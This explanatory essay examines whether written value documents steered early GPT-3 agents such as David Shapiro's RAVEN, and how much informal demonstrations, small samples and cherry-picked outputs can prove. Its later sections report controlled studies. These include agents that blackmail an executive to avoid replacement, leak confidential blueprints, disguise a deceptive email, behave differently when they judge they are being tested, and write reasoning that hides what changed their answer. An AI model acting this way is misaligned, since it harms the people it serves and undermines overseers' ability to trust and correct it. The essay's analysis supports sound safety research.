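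Shapiro said he stopped at 20 generations because they were "enough to demonstrate the principle" and the experiments had already taken over 800 calls. Cost was probably not the main obstacle to repeating them. At Davinci's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, 800 calls averaging 1,000 tokens would have cost $48, and he had put the cost of running his chatbot at over $1,000 a month. For later work, he planned longer prompt chains, several agents and simulated worlds. A reader of the thread suggested letting the agents talk to each other between generations. Either idea might have made a more interesting experiment, but both would have added new things to explain before anyone knew whether the first result could be repeated.

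### Training a model on the three goals

Shapiro also tried fine-tuning, which does not depend on keeping the goals in the prompt. He announced "early success" in a forum post, *Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, and demonstrated the tuned model in a video.

The tuned model was a source of advice for a separate chatbot. A program would add the model's comments on a conversation to the chatbot's corpus, and Shapiro expected these comments to push the chatbot towards better behaviour.

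Shapiro wrote that the Core Objective Functions would "intrinsically disagree with destructive desires", such as a wish to acquire weapons. "Intrinsically" overstates the effect of the goals themselves. Shapiro had created the training data, and a model tuned on the same three headings with callous examples underneath would probably give callous advice. The examples must therefore have supplied much of the goals' meaning. Training on examples is a sensible way to teach values, but it differs from writing six words and relying on the model to understand them.

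The method was plausible. Ouyang and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned language models on a small set of examples chosen to express particular values, and the models then kept to those values better when answering questions. Shapiro did not claim similar success. He called his first dataset "somewhat limited", said it needed "a lot of help", and expected reliability to improve as he added more examples.

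Even if the advice model were very good, the chatbot might not follow its advice. In Raven's conversation about nuclear fusion, the corpus contained suggestions under all three goals, but the reply showed no sign of them. Shapiro could have tested whether the tuned model's advice made a difference by having the chatbot answer the same messages with and without it. His larger hope was that training would make the goals part of an agent's character. To test that, he would have needed a separate experiment with prompts that did not name the goals.

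### GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX

Shapiro's follow-up to the RAVEN loops compared text-davinci-002 with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX-20B. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe the original as having 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the largest GPT-3, and weights that anyone could download. It suited Shapiro, who wanted designs that did not depend on OpenAI.

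This time the models had to evaluate goals for an AGI rather than adopt them. Class Central's listing for Shapiro's 48-minute video of the comparison, *Alignment Research*, includes goals such as minimising human suffering, maximising global GDP and increasing geopolitical power. Its topics also include the danger that pursuing geopolitical power would lead to more cyberattacks and warfare. Shapiro reported in the forum thread that the two models "performed very similarly overall" and failed in similar ways, though GPT-3 was more creative in one or two cases.

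If he was right, OpenAI's model was not the only one that could identify what is wrong with a crude goal. This supports the first part of the builders' case, that language models have a useful understanding of ordinary words. It does not show that a value statement steers an agent, because a model can explain the dangers of a goal in one prompt and then continue a story about a machine that pursues it.

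The comparison was also informal. Shapiro gave his overall impression in the thread, without scores. One chapter of the video is called "The inconsistency of GPT3", and if GPT-3's answers varied between attempts, he would have needed many attempts to show that the two models were equally good. He also admitted that both models "failed to engage with more complex or sophisticated objective functions." That was a serious limitation for his plans, since he expected the constitutions of later agents to fill many books.

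## How much can an informal demonstration prove?

On 17 July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted a reminder for GPT-3 users on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means running a prompt and reading the output. A right answer that luck can't explain shows that the model has the knowledge, but after a wrong answer, a better prompt might still work. Gwern (2020) reported in *GPT 3* that the prompt or the settings had often caused the failures people demonstrated. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post that compared story openings from four slightly different prompts, also warns that a failure is evidence only against the prompt.

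One good output is enough to show that a model can apply a value document, and the doctor's-office agent's plan for Clare comes close to being one. But no number of good outputs can prove the safety claim that an agent will never do harm, because the builder would have to cover every message the agent might receive. One bad output is enough to refute such a claim. Raven's advice to test for a mustard allergy by eating mustard, for example, disproved any claim that its censorship prompt always worked. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.

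Most practical questions about an agent concern how often it behaves well. In 2020 one user reported that GPT-3 did not recognise nonsense, citing its answer that a blade of grass has one eye. Another user then showed that GPT-3 could call out nonsense if its prompt contained examples of doing so, but not how often it would do so. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a similar prompt, in which the reply to a nonsensical question was "Yo be real", and published every question he ran with it. The model sometimes gave that reply to meaningful questions too. It also answered many quite easy questions with "I don't know", which Davis had allowed as an answer.

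A censorship clause can likewise block too little or too much. An agent that correctly refuses to diagnose Clare might also refuse to tell her when the office opens. Shapiro's printed examples mostly show that a clause can block what it should, and they give little evidence of how often it blocks harmless requests.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, so one result has no effect on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

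(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For all but small n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A single clean transcript rules out only the very highest failure rates. Even after 20 clean trials, an agent could still be failing about one time in seven. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests cat names, but not for one that talks to people about allergies.

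Lowering the bound to 1% was affordable. An agent that makes five calls per message, each filling GPT-3's context window, would use about three million tokens on 300 messages, which would have cost about $180 at Davinci's 2022 price. Reading and judging 300 replies would have been more of a burden for someone working in his spare time.

The bound also applies only to messages like those in the trials. If all 300 came from polite customers with blocked drains, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a user trying to extract the neighbour's secrets. Such a user will look for a wording that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

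### Why 20 turns are not 20 trials

Each RAVEN loop ran for 20 turns, but a loop that stayed on its subject does not amount to 20 independent successes, because each later turn built on a summary of the earlier ones. Once a loop had become an essay about suffering, it was likely to remain one, whatever effect the value statement had.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If any two turns have correlation r, then n turns carry about as much information as

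n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent trials. With r = 0, the 20 turns count in full. With r = 0.5, they are worth about 1.9 trials, and two clean trials leave an upper bound of 78%. With r = 1 they count as one. The formula is only a rough guide here, since it assumes that turns far apart are as alike as neighbouring ones. Nobody knows r for the RAVEN loops, but the summaries probably made it high. It is safer to count each loop as one trial of its value statement.

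Counted this way, a fair comparison needs many more loops. Suppose that one statement keeps a loop stable 80% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. A standard estimate of the runs needed for each statement is

7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.4)² ≈ 20

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Slightly stricter versions of the formula give 23 or more runs per statement, so about 20 to 25 would have been reasonable. With one run of each, the better statement would succeed and the worse one fail only 48% of the time, even though the difference between them is large. They would give the same result 44% of the time, and the worse statement would look better the other 8%. Fifty loops, 25 for each statement, would have cost about $400 at the price estimated earlier for Shapiro's six.

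### Was GPT-3 pretending not to understand parentheses?

An argument from the summer of 2020 shows how little a transcript can settle. Arthur Breitman had a character called John take lessons in balancing parentheses in AI Dungeon, and John kept getting it wrong. A string such as ( ) is balanced because every opening parenthesis has a closing one in the right place.

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this might be the first case of an AI pretending to be less intelligent than it was. GPT-3 could write some computer code, which is full of parentheses, so it may have recognised the pattern and written wrong answers because it predicted that John would give them. Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-3 might not have understood, but he was alarmed that nobody could tell. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could show definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that run, and urged the company to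 record inputs and random seeds so that anyone could reproduce such a case exactly.

The transcript fits at least three explanations. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task. It may have been able to do the task under another prompt, but not as part of a story about a struggling student. Or it may have worked out the right answer and then written a wrong one.

A LessWrong user used AI Dungeon to test whether the model was failing to recognize balanced expressions because it was playing a stupid character. If so, the user reasoned, a clever character should do better, and a machine better still. The user offered a character money for learning the rule, looked for mathematicians, and then tried a calculator that was supposed to display whether an expression was balanced. The mathematicians tended to write an unseen answer on a blackboard, and the narration then declared it correct. The calculator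 seemed more reliable at first, but soon rejected (A-B)^2, which is balanced. A simulated Python program did no better at spotting unbalanced code. The user concluded that the game was closer to autocomplete than to a clever actor.

Another participant used a different prompt, and GPT-3 got all four short strings right on the first attempt, without selection. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would get all four right one time in 16. The result therefore doesn't prove that GPT-3 had the ability, even though it looks like proof by Gwern's maxim. Someone with access to OpenAI's API posted code for a further test and found that GPT-3 could repair expressions like f(f(f(x))) but did badly with parentheses on their own. The model's ability was apparently uneven, which helps explain John's mistakes.

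The best proposal was to use the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its answers. A tester would ask the same question in two prompts, one about a clever person and one about a stupid person, and compare the probability of the correct answer. If it was much higher for the clever person, the character was affecting the result. This test would have been easy to run and informative, but it would not have shown that GPT-3 first worked out the right answer when it was answering as the stupid person.

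Nobody in the discussion produced the proof Yudkowsky had asked for. His suggestion lost support because more ordinary explanations fitted the evidence equally well. A model trained to predict text will often continue a story about a failing student with more failure. Breitman agreed that GPT-3 had not pretended, and thought much of the effect came from AI Dungeon.

The same ambiguity affects the value experiments, since a kind reply from Raven need not be due to its constitution.

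### The wrong model

Breitman was right to suspect the game. On 2 August 2020 its co-founder Nick Walton, writing as nickwalton00 (2020), said that the first output after any custom prompt came from the much weaker GPT-2. Latitude did this to stop people using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. Walton added that the game blocked certain tokens, cut off unfinished sentences and used only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, roughly half of GPT-3's context window. A value document at the start of a long game would therefore eventually drop out of the prompt unless the player used another feature to keep it there. Walton called the game a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities.

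His announcement undid one of the more careful amateur studies of values. In *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, Harth (2020) tested how often GPT-3 gives sensible answers to moral questions by interviewing a character named Amalia, a philanthropist and utilitarian. In the last question, button A kills ten random people and button B saves ten random children from malaria. Harth collected ten replies after building up the conversation turn by turn, and ten more after pasting in the same conversation all at once.

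In the turn-by-turn version, seven replies chose button B and three gave no answer. In the pasted version, Harth judged only five replies sensible. One of the others recommended pressing both buttons because the world is better off with more people. Harth had rerolled the earlier answers, discarding them and generating new ones until they were good, so he repeated the test without rerolling. This time, the turn-by-turn replies included five for button B and three for button A, and most of the replies in the pasted version were evasive.

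Harth concluded that the model's moral answers depended heavily on the conversation that led up to them. But the reply to a pasted conversation was the game's first output, which came from GPT-2, so Harth had been comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. The study measured the wrong thing even though it had two conditions, ten replies in each, and an honest account of the rerolls. Because Harth had published the whole procedure, readers could compare it with Walton's explanation and find the error.

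Even without the mix-up, ten trials were too few for a precise estimate, since five successes are compatible with true rates from about 19% to 81%. Harth recognised that the game could not show how often GPT-3 gives good moral answers, but thought it could still show that GPT-3 was capable of certain things.

### Rerolls and selection

Choosing among outputs is a normal way to use a language model for writing. Gwern read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's once the prompt was right. The rejected poems need not have been bad, but someone who reads only the selected GPT-3 poems sees roughly the best fifth of the output. An agent that sends its replies without review also sends the ones a person would have rejected.

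Retrying replies and keeping the best has a larger effect on longer transcripts. Suppose half of a model's replies are good. Only about 0.1% of ten-reply conversations will then be good throughout. If the user can try each reply up to three times and keep the best, the figure rises to 26%, even though the model is no better and the finished transcript doesn't show the retries.

Some people openly said that they had selected their examples. An AI Dungeon player who posted GPT-3's true and false answers to various questions in July 2020 admitted picking the most "sensational" ones. They added that GPT-3 usually gave the opposite answer and sometimes took on a role, such as a spy. Anyone who saw only the original posts would have been wrong about what the model usually wrote.

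*GPT-3 Gems* (2020), a collection of one user's favourite outputs, shows how little effort it takes to disclose how outputs were produced. The compiler told readers to assume an average of three rerolls per completion in one story, marked another passage as having none, and noted which outputs came from GPT-2. In the story, a character makes a sharp objection to a plan for controlling AIs. The compiler wondered whether GPT-3 had a reason for the objection or had just produced something that sounded clever, so they generated the explanation several times. They reported that about half of the attempts were coherent and correct, which gives a rough measure of how often GPT-3 could explain the objection.

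For comparison, *Experimenting with AI Dungeon* records a game whose author deliberately avoided cherry-picking. The player is a talking dog whose train from Glasgow to Manchester has been cancelled. The game soon places the dog on a train while it is still in the station. Later, a passenger called the Gamer follows the dog off the train and into a public toilet, and refuses repeated requests to leave. Amusing and relevant lines appear throughout, and an author who quoted only those could have produced an impressive page.

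Honesty from builders would not have entirely solved the problem, because readers also choose which demonstrations to share. A commenter on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* predicted that the demonstrations that spread furthest would be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human had done through the prompt.

Sceptics also selected their examples. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published the 157 tests behind a critical magazine article. They had first tried their prompts in AI Dungeon and dropped the ones it handled well, without keeping a record of them. GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of the 157 tests, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Marcus and Davis rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless", since they had chosen the prompts to be difficult. The results still include some clear failures. In one,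 GPT-3 writes "You are now dead" after someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

Davis and Marcus ran most prompts at two settings, which often gave different results. When the drink contained bleach, the model wrote at one setting that the drinker ended up in hospital, and at the other that the drink tasted fine. A builder testing a safety rule could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on the setting. Publishing all the tests also let other people use them. The blogger Scott Alexander took six of the prompts from their article while arguing that AI was on a clear path to human-level ability, and *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) responded to him.

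### Can anyone still run the old agents?

OpenAI withdrew all its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, according to *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the RAVEN loops or Raven's conversations on the models that Shapiro used. People can rebuild his programs around a newer model, but a good result might come from that model's training rather than from his programs.

The models could also change before they disappeared. The same researcher had found a prompt that, in early 2023, made davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, produce an insult every time. By the end of the year it did so in about 3% of runs, although OpenAI had not announced a change. Meanwhile, somebody online had suggested that the original results were invented. The researcher was not worried at first, since anyone could run the prompt. After the model changed, running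 the prompt no longer reproduced those results, but another person had already demonstrated the insult in a YouTube video.

Outsiders had long been uneasy about relying on a model that OpenAI controlled. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses a story from Gary Smith, a sceptic who had published some of GPT-3's sillier answers a few months earlier. OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default that January, so anyone who repeated an old test in the spring might unknowingly have used a different model.

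EleutherAI's models can be downloaded, so someone could partly repeat Shapiro's comparison with GPT-NeoX if they obtained the instruction-tuned version he used.

For everything else, the surviving evidence is what people wrote down at the time. Shapiro documented his work better than most, publishing prompts, data and code that let a reader check his descriptions against the outputs. The dates on his forum posts help show who had an idea first, but not whether it worked. The failures he reported, such as the mustard conversation, are some of his strongest evidence, because a single failure proves that an agent can fail, and he had no reason to invent them.

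### Laboratory papers also showed their best samples

Brown and colleagues printed the computer-generated news article that readers had found hardest to identify, with only 12% of their judgements correct. A hobbyist who posted only that article would deserve criticism. But the paper also gave the average accuracy over 25 articles, which was 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and it printed four poems that the researchers labelled as uncurated. For some examples in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the researchers picked prompts to illustrate a point but stated that they had not picked among the outputs.

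The laboratories' advantage was therefore that they usually reported how the whole set of outputs had done. Their scores were still provisional, because a benchmark score depends on the prompt, as a hobbyist's transcript does. Gwern describes later work showing that the GPT-3 paper had substantially underestimated the model's ability to translate French into English. The researchers at OpenAI had given the model ten worked examples, but it did better with a bare prompt and no examples.

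OpenAI could also decide who checked its results. Marcus and Davis wrote that it had refused them access to GPT-3, and they had to ask an acquaintance to run their tests.

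## Have the builders' claims held up in later controlled tests?

Researchers have since tested three of the builders' claims: that written values steer an agent, that an agent can catch its own bad proposals, and that people can learn an agent's intentions by reading its text. Unlike most of the builders, they ran the same task many times, with and without the feature they were testing. Nearly all of them used models far more capable than GPT-3, with much more training in following instructions, so even a sound result may not apply to Raven.

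### Do written values change what an agent does?

The strongest evidence that the builders' claims hold up comes from *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which had language models drive tractors across a pasture to bring in corn in a farming game. When an animal blocks the way, the program stops the tractor and the model chooses whether to drive over the animal without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel out of about 200. In one version of the prompt, the team's score depends on its harvest, teamwork and morality. The prompt does not define morality, but it tells the model to behave as it judges a moral agent should. The other version leaves those lines out.

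Nine models each played 30 shifts with each version. Five of six reasoning models (models trained to write out their thinking before they answer) had kill rates under 6% with the moral lines, and all six had kill rates above 84% without those lines. The models almost never hit the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. Brazilek and colleagues counted each 20-turn shift as one observation rather than 20, because the decisions within a shift affect each other.

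This is good evidence for the builders' claims. The models' training did not lead them to spare animals by default, although critics had suspected that a trained model might behave well without a value document. A single undefined word, with an instruction to act on it, changed their behaviour. Shapiro had expected the word "suffering" to work in the same way. However, the prompt presents morality as part of the team's score, so the models may have spared animals to earn points. The lines also failed on some models. GPT-4o mini, an older model with no reasoning mode, still drove over 98.8% of the animals and wrote in one message to the other driver, "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!"

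The effect was also easy to weaken. When Brazilek and colleagues added four bullet points about how the tractor works, the kill rate rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, whereas Shapiro had found that GPT-3 missed the point when its corpus grew too long. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the driving instructions may have changed the character the model was playing. That fits the critics' view that a value document is only one of the things in a prompt that shape the speaker.

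The models gave up very little by sparing an animal, and the one with the best harvest killed only three. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes a much harder test, in which the researchers made harmful behaviour seem the only way for an agent to serve its goal. The agent handles email for a fictional company, and its prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests. In one scenario, it learns from the emails that an executive is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, and that he is having an affair. In a second, a rival company asks it for confidential defence blueprints.

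Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs and leaked the blueprints in 96%. The researchers then told the agent in the prompt not to endanger people, use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell to 37% and leaking to 75%.

These rules are much like Shapiro's censorship clauses. The fall in blackmail is too large to be luck, so the rules had an effect. But the agent still committed blackmail in more than a third of the runs and leaked the blueprints in three quarters, although the prompt explicitly prohibited both. Anthropic admitted that the scenarios were contrived, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use. Still, the rules were unreliable when the agent's goal gave it a reason to break them, which is when a builder most needs a prohibition to work.

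Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, without the threat of replacement. The model leaked the blueprints in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first, 18% when the goal was collective welfare, 57% when it was American interests and 84% when it was individual autonomy. A written goal can therefore greatly change how often the model leaks, and a goal that sounds harmless can make leaks more common. The comparison is imperfect because the company's policy also changed each time, so that it always conflicted with the goal.

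For some models, the written goal seems to have created most of the danger. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs when it had the American goal and faced replacement by a model with different goals, but in none when it had no stated goal and its replacement shared its priorities. Shapiro worried about agents with bad goals or none, but paid less attention to whether an agent might do harm to protect a good one.

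Later Claude models pass the blackmail test, but Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to better training rather than better prompts. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on the character it had learned in training. A builder who gives such a model a new name and identity, as Shapiro did with Raven, might therefore make it behave worse. GPT-3 had no trained character of this kind, so renaming it did not carry this risk.

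### Small gains and one bad failure in medicine

Shapiro's main example of a constitution was for a doctor's office. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the missing comparison in medicine. They gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas, either without a constitution or with one of three in the prompt. Two drew on principles from the American Medical Association and guidance from the World Health Organization. The third was a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm", the credo behind Shapiro's first goal. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on criteria such as fairness and respect for the patient's choice. On a sample of 100 answers, the combined scores agreed with human annotators' scores almost as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

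| Constitution in the prompt | Average score, ten models | Lowest score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| American Medical Association | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.65 | 1.45 |

The average differences are small, mostly because the models did well without a constitution. They already averaged 1.89 out of 2 on promoting the patient's welfare. The critics were right, in this setting, that much of the good behaviour would have happened anyway. The models improved more on fairness and on respect for patients' choices, where they had started lower.

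The WHO guidance was the best choice for eight of the ten models on these dilemmas, but it reduced the score of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from 1.57 to 1.25. A constitution that works well on one model can therefore make another perform worse, and nobody could have predicted this from reading it. A trial with only 30 of the dilemmas, small enough for a hobbyist in 2021 to run, picked the same constitution as the full 400 about 90% of the time.

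Yang and colleagues tested single answers, and a model may behave differently as an agent. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found clear differences between the values that models express in multiple-choice answers and those they act on in tasks. They tested 14 models in more than 60,000 runs. The agents' values also changed with the software around the model, and changed more when the researchers steered them with "skills", packages of instructions for the agent. This supports the builders' view that an agent's written materials deserve as much attention as the model, but it also means that a value document tested in one program may work differently in another.

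### How much writing is enough?

Shapiro's three goals total only six words. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that so few words would usually be enough. It tested models with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Short default system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) had only a small effect on how much the models gave away, while more elaborate ones, such as those from DeepSeek and Grok, made several models significantly more generous. However, HarvestBench's moral lines had a huge effect despite being short, so relevance to the decision probably matters at least as much as length.

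Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of Shapiro's own goals. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023) presents them again as a way to keep a model's outputs ethical, but doesn't test them against other sets of goals. The nearest substitute is a pilot test by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They prompted GPT-4o to reflect on four principles from Buddhist thought, and its score on a safety benchmark improved, especially when the prompt combined the principles. Shapiro also thought that principles work better together, but only one of the four, reducing the suffering of all beings, has a counterpart in his list. The other three concern self-awareness and loosening rigid goals and boundaries.

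A document can also affect whole groups of agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) prompted agents to hold or lack each of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and their communities then developed differently. At least some of the "lacking" prompts described an opposite value, so the study compares different value statements more than it compares a statement with none. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gave agents about 200 tokens of English safety instructions and ethical principles, which claimed "absolute precedence" over anything the other participants told them. The study covered 16 languages and reports that such interventions could have the opposite of the intended effect, depending on the language.

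### A safety document for a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a value document on agents given two goals they could not both meet. A manager agent and eight coding agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even with everyone else discharged at $500, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

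A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the single agent's program caught 59 percentage points more of the cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. In another, one coder served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. They ran most combinations of model and remedy about 30 times.

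They also checked whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each improvement these three behaviours explained.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
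| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The document helped modestly on average, but not with every model. It did not make the agents more likely to test the whole program or notice harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part of the work. The lead helped mostly by giving an agent the job of looking for problems. Using both was the most reliable remedy, and it also did best in a second task, recommending news articles, although it only partly closed the gap for one model.

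This fits Shapiro's experience with Raven, whose replies often did not use the advice given under each goal in its corpus. A value document can make an agent more careful about what it is already working on without making it look for problems elsewhere. An agent wrote this document for a particular project, while Shapiro wrote a general one himself.

Later tests confirm that a value document can steer an agent, but under narrower conditions than the builders hoped. The document works best when the model would not otherwise consider the issue and complying takes little effort. It works less well when it conflicts with the agent's task, and unrelated instructions can weaken its effect.

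Shapiro's constitutions probably had some effect on the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, but there is much less reason to think they affected the base models in his public code. The closest evidence comes from *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), whose agents played text games using Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Adding a statement to the prompt that encouraged good behaviour reduced the agents' ethical violations without lowering their scores much. OpenAI also found that InstructGPT was less toxic when prompted to be respectful.

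### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Self-critique is harder for some mistakes than for others. A model that gets a sum wrong may lack the knowledge to spot the error, but a model that has drafted a message about the pipes at number 12 only needs to compare the draft with a rule, because the offending detail is in the draft.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Researchers still disagreed about this two years later, and *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out reasoning tasks for that reason. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) inserted mathematical and logical errors to test whether models would correct them. The models often failed to do so even when they had the necessary knowledge.

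The problem seems to depend partly on whether a model treats the text as its own. The same researchers found a pattern in the models' internal activity associated with roles in a conversation. They warn that someone could suppress self-correction by pushing a model away from the state linked to outside text. The finding is mildly encouraging for prompt chaining, because a program such as the plumber's agent could easily present a draft to the model in a new call as if someone else had written it.

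The best models have since improved a great deal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. A model could hardly do that without catching some of its own errors. The 2023 finding is therefore out of date for these models, but it probably still applies to GPT-3, because OpenAI had not trained that model to reason at length or check its work.

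Checking conduct has generally gone better. The 2025 study that left out reasoning found that moral self-correction works, but called the effect superficial because earlier research had found little change in how the model represents immorality internally. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds that models can identify what is immoral in their output but struggle to identify the cause when correcting it. The models rely on shortcuts based on patterns in their training examples. This may not matter to a customer who sees only the corrected message, but shortcuts are less likely to work in unusual cases, when a builder most needs the check.

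The wording of the check may matter too. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) has a model judge whether a behaviour is acceptable, then prompts it to "find mistakes" in its answer and revise it, for up to three rounds. Because the prompt is the same even when the first answer was right, the model might invent a mistake and abandon a good answer. Shapiro asked the model how a proposal would serve the three goals, which risked the opposite error of keeping a bad proposal.

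Review by other agents is not a reliable solution either. Srinivasan and colleagues tried six kinds of review. Separate reviewers, fellow coders or the manager checked each piece of work, with either general or safety-focused instructions, and a coder could not finish a task until the reviewer approved it. None of the six reliably closed the safety gap in the two programming tasks. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so this was close to a model reviewing its own work, though without the memory of having written it.

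Instructing the safety-focused reviewers to consider the whole system was not enough to solve the problem. Unlike them, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could fix problems itself instead of sending work back to a coder. An agent that tests the program on the labelled patient records also gets outside feedback, which Huang and colleagues had found missing from self-correction. A builder would probably gain more from giving an agent something to check its work against than from adding another round of criticism.

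Recognising a bad action is also not enough to prevent it. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that using the affair was "risky and unethical", then that it might be the most effective option. Raven had a similar weakness. The plumber's agent avoids it because an ordinary program acts on the verdict.

Builders also hoped that an agent would behave better if it thought before acting. In HarvestBench, models killed many more animals when the researchers turned their reasoning off, although the moral lines had a larger effect. But agents using Llama 2 7B did worse on ethical measures when they reasoned step by step. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* suggests that the cause may be the small model or a poor reasoning prompt. Either explanation could apply to GPT-3.

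The claim about self-critique has therefore held up for conduct, as long as the fault is visible in the draft and something outside the model acts on the model's judgment. For reasoning, early evidence went against the claim, which became more plausible only after developers trained models to reason. The results for conduct are evidence against Shapiro's decision not to check every finished reply.

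### What written reasoning reveals

Shapiro's claim that an agent thinking in natural language could not hide its intentions was the boldest of the three, and it has held up worst. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues put hints about the answers into test questions. When a model used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time. A reader would often have seen a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer. Anthropic's report on the blackmail tests cited this study as a reason for caution in interpreting the models' reasoning.

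But the reasoning in the blackmail tests was surprisingly explicit. GPT-4.5 wrote that using the executive's personal situation was "the best strategic move". In another run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated security alert, and its plan included the step "Frame as automated system detection". The email alone would have deceived a reader, but the plan showed that the disguise was deliberate. In this run at least, Shapiro was right that keeping the agent's notes is valuable.

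Written reasoning can also help to predict behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted, and ran the scenario 500 times. Of the 107 runs in which the output stated that the situation was real, about 59 ended in blackmail, compared with about 21 of the 324 in which it stated that the situation was a test. The statement may not have caused the difference, but someone who read it could have predicted much better what the agent would do next.

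The same result makes every test of prompted values harder to interpret. If a model behaves better when its output identifies the situation as a test, good behavior in tests may exaggerate how well it would follow a value document in ordinary use.

Srinivasan and colleagues give further evidence that an agent's records are worth reading. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and note whether the agent had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it, with a quotation for each finding. In the sepsis task, these notes explained most of the difference between teams and single agents. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the difference for only one of the five models. The transcripts record what agents did as well as what they wrote about it, so this is stronger evidence for keeping full logs than for trusting an agent's explanations.

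Some explanations were clearly unreliable. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most merciful model in HarvestBench, ran over a boar and gave the reason "boar is safe to pass per briefing", but the briefing did not mention boars. It described one hay bale as "safe to flatten" and avoided another so as not to damage it. Each decision came from a new call with no memory of the earlier ones, much as in a GPT-3 agent, so these reasons need not have reflected a lasting policy. A builder who used one message to predict the next decision would often be wrong.

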